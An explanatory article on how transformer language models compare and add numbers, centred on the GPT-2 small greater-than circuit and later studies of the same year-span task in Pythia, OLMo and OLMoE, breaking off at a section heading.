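# How language models compare and add numbers: from GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit to larger models

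## How a transformer holds a number and how its workings are tested

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of text and don't program the rules of arithmetic into it. Many language models still complete "36 + 21 =" with "57", and GPT-2 small, a weak model that OpenAI released in 2019, favours years after 1732 over earlier ones for the end of a war that began that year. The models must do these calculations with the millions or billions of numerical weights set in training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out where the calculations happen and by what steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

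Comparing and adding small numbers are useful tasks for studying how a model works because the right answer is always known and a researcher can change one number while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. However, the evidence is narrow. Most of the studies use numbers below 100 or 1,000 and look only at answers that the model produces in one step, without written working.

### From tokens to logits

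Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the prompt "36 + 21 =" is enough to show the parts. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units in which the model works. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, these are 36, +, 21 and =. The model then looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step from one layer to the next, at any one position, as

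h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP adds. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream, which does no processing itself, as a communication channel. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, where every later component can read it.

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, never the reverse, so the vector at 36 can't hold anything about 21. The model makes its prediction at the last position, the equals sign, whose vector starts out with no information about either number, so heads have to bring both there. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works only on the vector at a single position. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads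 and one MLP of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the equals sign into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each head or MLP contributed to the logit for 57. Often a small set of components and connections is responsible for most of the behaviour. Researchers call that set a circuit if it can reproduce the behaviour on its own.

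### How models cut numbers into tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer gives frequent strings their own token and splits the rest. It splits most years into two halves, so 1732 becomes 17 and 32, but 1700 and the years of the 20th century are single tokens. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) excluded all single-token years from their tests in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* because the tokenizer never produces 17 followed by 00 from ordinary text, so training doesn't teach GPT-2 to predict that sequence.

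Three models often used to study addition have a single token for each small integer: GPT-J up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition on pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, whose sums are at most 198, so every answer was a single token in all three models. Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers above 999 into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a proposal for building a calculator into that model. It therefore splits 1732 into 173 and 2, rather than 1 and 732 as a comma would. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that using commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right markedly improved their arithmetic, although the gap between left and right grouping narrowed in larger models.

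Other model families give each digit its own token, so no single token stands for 46. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen among these families. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers. They looked for the model's representation of each number at its last digit, because that is the first position where the model has processed the whole number. They also chose pairs of numbers with different leading digits, so that the first digit of the answer would show which number the model had picked.

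Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that the larger obstacle to comparing studies is that models output numbers differently. Given 347 + 231, Llama 3 must produce 578 in a single pass through its layers. Google's Gemma 2 writes digit by digit, so it needs only the 5 on its first pass and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes. Baeumel and colleagues searched Gemma 2 9B, just before it wrote the first digit, for neurons that respond to particular digit places. They found a great many for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank drastically after a few layers, and none for the units. If a study finds last-digit neurons in Llama but not in Gemma, the discrepancy may therefore reflect only a difference in tokenizers.

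### Lines, circles and helices

A transformer represents a number as a vector, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B. Arithmetic depends on how the vectors for different numbers are positioned relative to one another.

The simplest arrangement is a line, where a direction in the space represents size and 46 lies further along it than 36. To compare two numbers, the model only has to check which vector reaches further in that direction. Addition also works in principle, since 36 steps and another 21 make 57, but it requires precision. If the line holds every number from 0 to 99, one step is about a hundredth of its length, and a small error turns 57 into 56 or 58.

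A number's position on a circle records its remainder but not its size. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360 × n/T degrees. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 makes three full turns and stops at 216 degrees, the same place as every other number that ends in 6. Neighbouring digits are a tenth of a turn apart, which makes them hard to confuse. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. To add 36 and 21, for example, 216 degrees plus 36 degrees makes 252 degrees, which is the angle for 7, the last digit of 57. The Clock algorithm, which several researchers have proposed as the way transformers add, consists of this step on one or more circles. A circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A circle of period 100 gives each number below 100 its own place, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart and 99 is right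 next to 0. Circles are poorly suited to deciding which of two numbers is larger.

Each point on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, which researchers call Fourier features. Combining a circle with a line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On a helix of period 10, 36 and 46 lie in the same direction from the central axis, one full turn apart in height. The height gives a number's rough size, such as somewhere in the fifties, and the direction gives its last digit, so the two together identify the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a number helix with one line and four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

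### Interfering with a running model

A regular shape in the vectors does not prove that the model calculates with it. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes.

Ablation is the bluntest test. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If GPT-J stops answering 57 when a certain head is ablated, that head helped produce the answer, but ablation doesn't show how. The head may have carried the 36, or only helped to mark the text as a sum.

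Activation patching is more selective because it uses a second prompt. Suppose the original prompt is "33 + 21 =", whose answer is 54. The researcher first runs the model on "36 + 21 =" and saves the vector at the first number in one layer, such as layer 5. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one. If the logit for 57 rises, the saved vector carried the first number in a form that later layers use. Repeating this layer by layer shows where the information travels. Once attention heads have copied 33 to the equals sign, for example, patching at the first number has little effect. Baeumel and colleagues patched attention layers at the last position of Llama 3 8B and found that the second number arrives there at layer 15 and the first at layer 16.

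The second prompt determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here are sums containing 21, so a component that responds only to the plus sign gives the same output in each, and patching it changes nothing, even though the model may need it to add. Likewise, a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt the researcher used, and it may not hold for four-digit numbers or sums written in words.

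Altering the output of one component, such as GPT-J's MLP 18, also changes the input to MLP 19 and everything after it, so the change in the final output combines direct and indirect effects. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, limits the change to one route. The researcher holds the other components at their original values and lets the new signal reach only the chosen receiver. With the logits as receiver, this measures how much MLP 18 raises the score for 57 directly, rather than through later components.

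The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them. It takes a vector from a middle layer, applies the unembedding as if the vector were the last layer's output, and lists the tokens that score highest. If 57 tops the list at the equals sign several layers before the end, the model has the answer by then. In early layers the list is often nonsense, which may only mean that the information is in a form the unembedding cannot decode. Applying the lens to the output of a single head or neuron shows which answers' scores that component raises or lowers.

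Studies also score these tests in different units, which makes their effect sizes hard to compare. Kantamneni and Tegmark report how much the logit of the correct sum rises. Hanna and colleagues report a difference between probabilities, while Hindupur and colleagues mostly report how often a patch changes the answer in the predicted way. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer differences between logits, and warn that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

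### Readable, sufficient, necessary

Reports of such experiments often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The weakest claim is that a researcher can read some piece of information out of the model. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering the MLPs that matter for their task lie in order of the start year. This order seems well suited to comparing years, but the model did the task about as well after they removed the dimensions that held it. When they went further and erased all the year information that a linear method can extract from the attention heads' output, the model's score fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues call that drop slight. Seventeen points is a noticeable loss, but the model could clearly still do the task.

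A stronger claim is that some part of the model is enough to steer the answer. The evidence is a patch like the one above, from the prompt with the wanted answer into the other prompt. Such a patch can succeed without touching the place where the calculation happens, because a vector saved late in the model already contains the results of all earlier layers. Putting it back restores 57 even if the model did the addition ten layers earlier.

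Patching a single direction within a vector can also produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. The direction may combine two unrelated ones, one that differs between the two prompts but does not affect later layers, and another that could affect them but does not normally vary with the prompt. Because the prompts differ along the first, the patch changes the value along the second, and the answer changes through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

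To test whether the model needs a part, researchers do the opposite and break that part in a run that would otherwise give the right answer. Neither result implies the other. Suppose one head brings 36 to the equals sign and another brings 21, and the second prompt changes both numbers. Restoring one head alone will not bring back 57, although breaking either one ruins the answer. Now suppose two heads both bring 36, and either is enough. Breaking one changes little, which could be mistaken for evidence that it plays no part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. Hindupur and colleagues say that much of their evidence on Qwen2.5-7B shows that the directions they found are sufficient, and they don't claim that the model would fail without them.

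Hanna and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit both ways. They scored the model by the probability it gave to years after the start year minus the probability it gave to all other years. When they gave the real start year only to the circuit, and gave the rest of the model a prompt with the year changed to end in 01, the score was 72.7%, most of the original 81.7%. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 now gave more probability to the wrong years than to the right ones.

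## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues measured those scores on a task chosen to suit GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and is weak at mathematics. The task is a comparison that occurs in ordinary prose. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model has to supply the last two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense.

### The year-span task

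All the prompts follow this template. The noun comes from a list of 120 things that can last for a while, such as sieges, marriages and comas, and the first two digits of the year run from 11 to 17. The last two digits of the start year (YY) run from 02 to 98, so every prompt has at least one valid answer (99) and one invalid one (01). On these prompts, GPT-2's most likely answer was always valid, and 98.6% of its five most likely answers were valid. When the start year is 1732, the probabilities are low up to 32 and jump at 33. They drop again 15 to 20 years later, probably because the wars and dynasties in the training text seldom lasted longer.

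Hanna and colleagues measured this behaviour with two numbers, averaged over 10,000 prompts. If p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y, the first is

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)

It can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 averages 81.7%. If two-digit years took up all the probability, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. But a model could get a perfect score without looking at the start year at all, by always answering 99. The second number guards against this:

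cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

For the 1732 prompt, this is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. A model that always answers 99 gets zero on nearly every prompt. GPT-2 averages only 6.0% because the valid probability is spread over many years, leaving little for any single year. Both scores vary a good deal between prompts, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 7.2 percentage points.

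### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second set of prompts, identical except that the start year ends in 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Every real start year is later than 01, so a component that receives the 01 prompt but otherwise works as usual will raise the probability of years that are too early, such as 10 or 20 for a war that began in 1732. This worsens the model's predictions more visibly than silencing the component would.

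The researchers worked backwards from the logits. First, for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn, they used the 01 input only on the component's direct path to the logits and measured how far the probability difference fell over 490 prompts. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 stood out, as did attention head a9.h1 (layer 9, head 1). Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last.

These MLPs need the start year, which appears several tokens before the end of the prompt, so attention heads have to move it to them. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated the search, this time for components that affect the answer through the MLPs. They found that MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 10 can affect the answer both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both routes at once and found that it depends mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and, again, on a9.h1. MLP 8 depends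 on six more heads: a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5 and a5.h1.

The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, out of 156 components. This is the circuit that scored 72.7% when only it received the real start year, and −36.6% when only it received 01. Hanna and colleagues report the 72.7% as 89.5% of the original score, though the rounded figures give 89.0%. In the same test, the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the intact model, at 8%. The negative score fits a circuit that still works but uses the wrong start year. It raises the probability of years soon after 01, which are too early for most prompts.

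Other circuits of similar size and location scored very low if they shared no head, or no MLP, with the original. Once a circuit kept a complete path from the input through a head and an MLP to the logits, each additional component it shared with the original raised its score, with MLPs raising it most.

The circuit described so far starts in the middle of the model, but an appendix traces it back to the input tokens. An attention head selects positions to read from and copies information from them, and the researchers patched these two functions separately. Patching what the seven heads copy destroyed performance completely. Patching how they select positions reduced it by about 15%, since the heads pay less attention to the start year when it is 01. The copied information comes mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which work at the position of the start year. When the researchers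 added these components to the circuit and ran the rest of the early layers on 01 input, the score was still 71.5%.

### What the heads and MLPs do

At the last position, the heads in the circuit attend to the start year. The logit lens shows that their output raises the logit for YY more than for any other token. This directly favours an invalid answer, such as a war from 1732 to 1732. Hanna and colleagues interpret the output as the heads' way of passing the start year to the MLPs.

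Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weights of three of these heads into separate directions using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. In a9.h1, one direction gave the start year the highest attention score in every prompt, and another did so in 99.8% of them. In a6.h9, one direction did so in every prompt. This supports the earlier interpretation that the heads attend to the start year, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't patch these directions to test whether the comparison depends on them.

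The MLPs turn the peak at YY into a step. According to the logit lens, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after YY. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which puts a limit on how long the event can last. The output of MLP 8 shows only a trace of YY and no step. To see why it mattered anyway, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct route to the logits and then, separately, its routes through the later MLPs. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10:

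| MLP | Performance lost by patching the direct route | Performance lost by patching routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last MLP, so its whole effect on the logits is direct. MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs, MLP 10 mainly changes the logits directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. Each percentage comes from a separate run, so the percentages are not shares of a total. The 56% for MLP 10 will include both the loss of its normal contribution and the harm from the wrong years it now raises.

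### Why the comparison takes several neurons

The position of the step has to change with the start year. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer to how the MLPs shift it, but they examined MLP 10 neuron by neuron. They patched the direct effect of each of its 3,072 neurons on the logits. Patching most neurons hardly changed the score, and a small number accounted for most of the effect.

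None of these could do the comparison alone, because a neuron can only scale the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. For start year x and possible end year y, what neuron i adds to the logit of y is, apart from a final rescaling, a product of two numbers:

aᵢ(x) × wᵢ(y)

Here a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the start year, and w is a fixed weight for each end year. Suppose a neuron correctly raises both 45 and 75 when the start year is 30. When the start year is 60, it should lower 45 and still raise 75. But a new start year changes only a, which multiplies both weights, so the neuron can only strengthen, weaken or reverse its effect on both years together. It cannot lower 45 while still raising 75.

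A sum of several such products doesn't have this limitation. The following example uses three neurons, four possible end years and invented numbers:

| Addition to the logit of each end year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A (fires for every start year) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Neuron B (fires only for start year 30) | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C (fires only for start year 70) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
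| Total for start year 30 (A + B) | −3 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Total for start year 50 (A alone) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Total for start year 70 (A + C) | −3 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

Neuron A boosts the same end years whatever the start year, and this pattern is correct for a start year of 50. Neurons B and C adjust the pattern for start years of 30 and 70. In all three totals, the positive numbers begin at the first end year after the start year.

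The real neurons are less regular. Like neuron A, the fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 always raises the logits of later years. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few valid answers remain. The third adds nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 but has a distinct pattern for the rest. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly compute greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a clear jump between YY and YY + 1. The logit lens ignores a rescaling step that GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding, so Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis of the top ten with path patching and found the same patterns, differing only in size.

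*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a shorter description of the same MLP. It uses a transcoder, a substitute network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output while using only a few of its units, called features, at a time. In a transcoder for MLP 10, the features that varied most across the prompts each fired when the start year fell in a certain range, and raised the model's output for the years that followed. A handful of these features recovered most of GPT-2's score, and matching this took many more of the original neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, made the score fall sharply and removed the advantage over neurons. Even the full transcoder fell short of the original MLP. The important features received the start year through a9.h1, as in the circuit. Strictly, the explanation in terms of a few overlapping ranges of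 years describes the transcoder, which only approximates MLP 10.

### The order of the years

A simpler explanation would be that GPT-2 arranges the years along a number line, from which the MLPs could read the start year's position. Hanna and colleagues looked for this order with principal component analysis, projecting the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. In the vectors entering MLP 8, the start years increased clockwise. The output of a7.h10 had the same order, but that of a7.h8, a head outside the circuit, did not. The heads don't need to create the order, because it already exists in the vectors that GPT-2 looks up for the year tokens, except for 02 to 09, which form a separate cluster.

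But the researchers could not show that the model uses this order, because the score was still 64.7% after linear erasure. The MLPs may use the start year in some form that a linear method can't detect, or part of the information may reach them by another route. The patching evidence about which components matter in GPT-2 small is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they represent the year. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Hindupur and colleagues later found number directions that change the outcome of comparisons.

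### Other prompts that use the circuit

Hanna and colleagues next tested whether GPT-2 uses the circuit for more than this one sentence. They tried three other prompts in which a larger number is a reasonable continuation, and GPT-2 did well on all of them, with probability differences of at least 69%. For each prompt, they then ablated every connection outside the year-span circuit and measured how much of the performance remained.

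On the prompt "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit kept 98.8% of GPT-2's performance. It kept 88.9% on a prompt about the price of a luxury item, such as a necklace that ranges from $1732 to $17-something. This result is more informative because the numbers are no longer years. On a bare sequence, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", the circuit kept only 67.8%. GPT-2 also relied on MLP 7 and two more heads, a7.h11 and a6.h1, for this prompt, and adding them to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%.

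GPT-2 also activates the circuit when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it should predict a number below 32, but it predicts one above. It makes the same mistake with dates BC, where a dynasty that began in 732 BC has to end in a lower-numbered year. In both cases, the year-span circuit on its own reproduces more than 90% of the wrong behaviour. Patching the circuit's components makes the model worse at the original task but better at these two.

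GPT-2 behaves similarly on random sequences of years from one century. Any continuation is valid, but after a short sequence GPT-2 mostly picks a number above the last one. The same circuit produces this preference, which fades as the sequence grows and is gone by 20 numbers. These cases suggest that a familiar pattern activates the circuit, either two numbers that look like the ends of a range or an unfinished series. The meaning of "started" or "BC" seems to have little influence.

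GPT-2 also doesn't use the circuit on some prompts where it would help. On prompts like "1732 is smaller than 17", the model always repeats the number it has just seen, here 32. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often adds one to the last number, although the sequence goes up in twos. When a sequence is decreasing, its predictions are spread about evenly above and below the last number. For all of these prompts, it relies on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs.

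### Memory or arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues consider two explanations for this ability. GPT-2 might have a general grasp of numbers, as the order in its year vectors seems to suggest. Or the circuit might be a lookup table, in which the heads pass 32 to the MLPs and the MLPs raise the probabilities of a memorized list of years after 32. Finding a circuit doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model could use one to look up memorized answers.

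Hanna et al. conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic. They doubt that it is general arithmetic because GPT-2 fails at related operations such as "less than" and "equal to", and because they found no causal role for the ordered representation. But they argue that the model does more than recall whole sentences. It recognizes, though imperfectly, that a prompt calls for a larger number, picks out the number to compare with, and sends it to the same mechanism whether the prompt is about wars, prices or sequences.

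The second argument rules out only the simplest kind of memorization. A table with one entry for each two-digit start year would be small, and a model could use it for many kinds of prompt. The transfer tests don't exclude such a table, because they change the words around the numbers but still compare two-digit tokens that GPT-2 has probably seen in many ranges. To distinguish a table from a rule, researchers would need to test number pairs that never appeared in training, which these experiments don't do. Hanna and colleagues list the small model, the small dataset and the simplicity of the task as limitations. Other researchers have since studied the same task in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE.

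### A test for automatic methods

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and the year-span task soon became a standard test for programs that do it automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that follows much the same steps as the manual search. ACDC starts at the output and tests each connection into a component by replacing its value with the value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection if the model's predictions shift by less than a chosen threshold. Then it moves to the components further back.

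On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in their circuit. The agreement is good, although covering every type does not mean recovering every head. Conmy and colleagues report that the methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

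ACDC treats a connection as part of the circuit either at every token position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that a connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can then appear unimportant, because its effects cancel when summed. A connection that matters slightly everywhere can also outrank one that is essential at a single position. Their method evaluates connections separately at each position, including those through which a head reads from earlier tokens. To save time, it estimates the effect of each patch from the model's gradients (how sensitive the score is to small changes) instead of running every patch. They first tested it on the year-span prompts, with the same 01 replacements and 500 examples each for finding and testing the circuit. The circuits were about as faithful to GPT-2's behaviour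 as those from the older approach, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. This makes sense for a task where the start year matters at one position and the answer at another.

The task may now be too easy to show which methods are better. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares three gradient-based methods on it, and all of them keep between 93% and 100% of the model's performance with 97 to 98% of the connections removed. Researchers still use the task largely because earlier studies did. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses it, along with one other well-known GPT-2 task, for a fair comparison with previous work.

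Good scores on the task can also be misleading. Ahmad and colleagues deleted over 95% of the directions in GPT-2's heads and MLPs and described the impact on performance as minimal. But the reduced model's exact-match score on greater-than was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on their two other tasks. The reduced model therefore often behaves differently from the original, though its comparison isn't necessarily broken. With dozens of valid end years, a model's top answer can change and still be correct.

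Even the manually identified circuit varies between studies. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) evaluates its method against a manual list of eight heads. Seven are the heads listed above, and the eighth is a6.h1, which Hanna and colleagues needed only for number sequences. The circuit found by the method has a probability difference of 0.761, close to the 0.768 reported in the same paper for the manual circuit.

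Near-ties like this may be common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a simple copying task in five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave the same result. If greater-than behaves the same way, the manual circuit may be one of several that would work, and a program that returns a different one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers also found that a circuit's measured accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points too high when a test keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components. The 72.7% for GPT-2 small comes from a stricter test, which let the real start year through only along the listed paths.

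## The same year-comparison task in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Two later studies tested the year-span task on models newer than GPT-2 small, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, report that models of very different sizes solve simple tasks with the same kinds of components. Xu (2026), in the preprint *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compares three models that all do the task almost perfectly. Ablating the heads that attend most to the start year ruins one model's performance but barely affects the top answers of the other two. Xu concludes that researchers have to work out the circuit separately for each model.

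### Circuits across the Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained by the research group EleutherAI on the same 300 billion tokens of text. EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model during training, so Tigges and colleagues, who include the first author of the GPT-2 study, could follow a circuit both during training and across model sizes. They searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured only performance for the two largest models, because the search would have taken too much computation. They used 200 year-span prompts, with the same 01 replacements and the same probability difference as in the GPT-2 study.

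Patching every connection in turn, as ACDC does, would have been too slow for so many copies. The researchers used a faster method called EAP-IG, which estimates how much each connection from a component u to a later component v matters:

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) × (average sensitivity of the loss to v's input)

The change is the difference between u's outputs on the 01 prompt and the real prompt. The sensitivity is a gradient, averaged over five points between the two prompts. The number of runs this takes doesn't grow with model size. The researchers then ranked the connections by the size of their scores and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from the 01 prompt. They considered sets ranging from one connection to 5% of the total. Tigges and colleagues say there is no definitive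 way to check whether such a set is complete.

By the end of training, every model except the smallest did about equally well on the task. Models from 160 million parameters up also learned it at about the same rate, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that larger models learn some tasks faster.

To explain the shared timing, they looked at two kinds of attention head. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit. The year-span prompt has this form, since 32 follows the first 17 and the prompt ends with another 17. An induction head would therefore attend to 32 and raise its logit, much as the heads in GPT-2's circuit do. A successor head attends to an item in an ordered series, such as 11 or Thursday, and raises the logit of the next one, 12 or Friday. After 1732 it would raise the logit of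 33, which is already a valid answer without further computation by the MLPs.

In most Pythia models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. The ability to do the year-span task followed immediately, and successor heads appeared around the same time. The search also found both kinds of head in the models' circuits. Tigges and colleagues are reasonably certain that these heads are responsible for the ability.

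The timing is weaker evidence than the heads' presence in the circuits, although their presence doesn't show how much the comparison depends on them. The saved copies from that stage of training are about 2 billion tokens apart, so they show only roughly the order in which things appear. Many parts of the model form in this period, so a head that forms then need not have anything to do with years. For example, name-mover heads, which copy people's names in a different task, also appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

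### Heads that change roles

The components kept changing after the models had learned the task. In Pythia-160m, head 5.9 (layer 5, head 9) was the main successor head for much of training. Towards the end, it lost this behaviour as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance remained stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which some components make up for the loss of others, may have helped, but they did not investigate how one head replaces another.

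They identified successor heads from the weights alone. For each item in a list of numbers, weekdays and months, they checked whether the head would raise the next item more than any other item in the list. By this measure 11.0 does the same job as 5.9, but heads with the same label can play different parts in a circuit. GPT-2's heads pass the start year to later MLPs, whereas head 11.0 is in the last layer of Pythia-160m, so it can do little except change the logits directly.

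Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components. More of their heads had the same role, and the heads didn't necessarily become more specialized.

Tigges and colleagues used a different task, indirect object identification, to test whether a model still follows the same steps after its heads have changed roles. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia, early heads detect that John has appeared twice, middle heads steer later ones away from John, and late heads raise Mary or lower the repeated name. For each step, the researchers used path patching to measure what share of the heads' effect came from heads of the expected kind. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the late heads. They stayed steady through the rest of training even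 as individual heads took on or lost these roles. There were small differences between models. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160m lacks duplicate-token heads, which the larger models use to detect the repeated name.

This is good evidence of a stable algorithm for that task, but attention heads do nearly all of its computation. In the year-span task, MLPs did the comparing, at least in GPT-2 small. The paper's main text refers to Appendix A for a brief analysis of the greater-than circuits, but in the revised version of November 2024 that appendix covers only indirect object identification. The case for a stable year-comparison algorithm in Pythia therefore rests on similar performance, timing and kinds of heads.

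### Three models of about the same size

Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and sends each token through only 8 of them, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo and OLMoE on similar text, while Pythia was trained on an older collection called the Pile.

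The 500 prompts follow the GPT-2 template, with start years ending in 02 to 88. Xu counted an answer as correct if the most likely next token was a two-digit number greater than the last two digits of the start year. He also measured a logit margin, the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the earlier ones.

In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most strongly from the last token to the last two digits of the start year, relative to their attention elsewhere. He then replaced the output of these heads with its average over the prompts. As a control, he did the same to random sets of five other heads in the same layers, which barely reduced performance in any of the models. He also ablated previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one.

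| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Points lost without the five start-year heads | 68.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Points lost without the previous-token heads | 0 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Logit margin of the intact model | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Pythia 1B clearly needs at least some of its five heads. In OLMo, the top answer nearly always stays the same, but the margin falls by 1.98, or about 40%. The five heads therefore contribute to OLMo's preference for later years, although the accuracy figure doesn't show this. For this reason, Xu argues that such studies should report margins as well as accuracy.

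OLMoE seems to depend more on its previous-token heads than on its start-year heads, and Xu suggests that its comparison builds on the previous-token heads. But the difference is small. Removing eight previous-token heads lowers accuracy by 6.0 points, or 30 of 500 answers, while removing only five start-year heads lowers it by 4.6 points, or 23 answers. The margin falls slightly more without the start-year heads (2.33) than without the previous-token heads (2.21).

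The two kinds of head may also be parts of the same route, though Xu did not test this. Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 how an induction head can rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head marks 32 as the token that came after 17, which lets the induction head find it when 17 appears again. If OLMoE works this way, removing either kind of head interrupts the route that carries the start year, and the model may be more like GPT-2 than it seems.

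Xu has stronger evidence about OLMoE from two other tasks. When the model had to continue series such as weekdays, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 57.6 points, while removing the heads chosen for that task lowered it by 1.7. When it had to recall which city a named person lives in, the drops were 37.6 and 9.2 points. But on the task with John and Mary, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models tend to rely on previous-token heads unless the task mainly requires copying a name. He calls this a starting hypothesis, and so far it is based on one such model.

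### How far the results conflict

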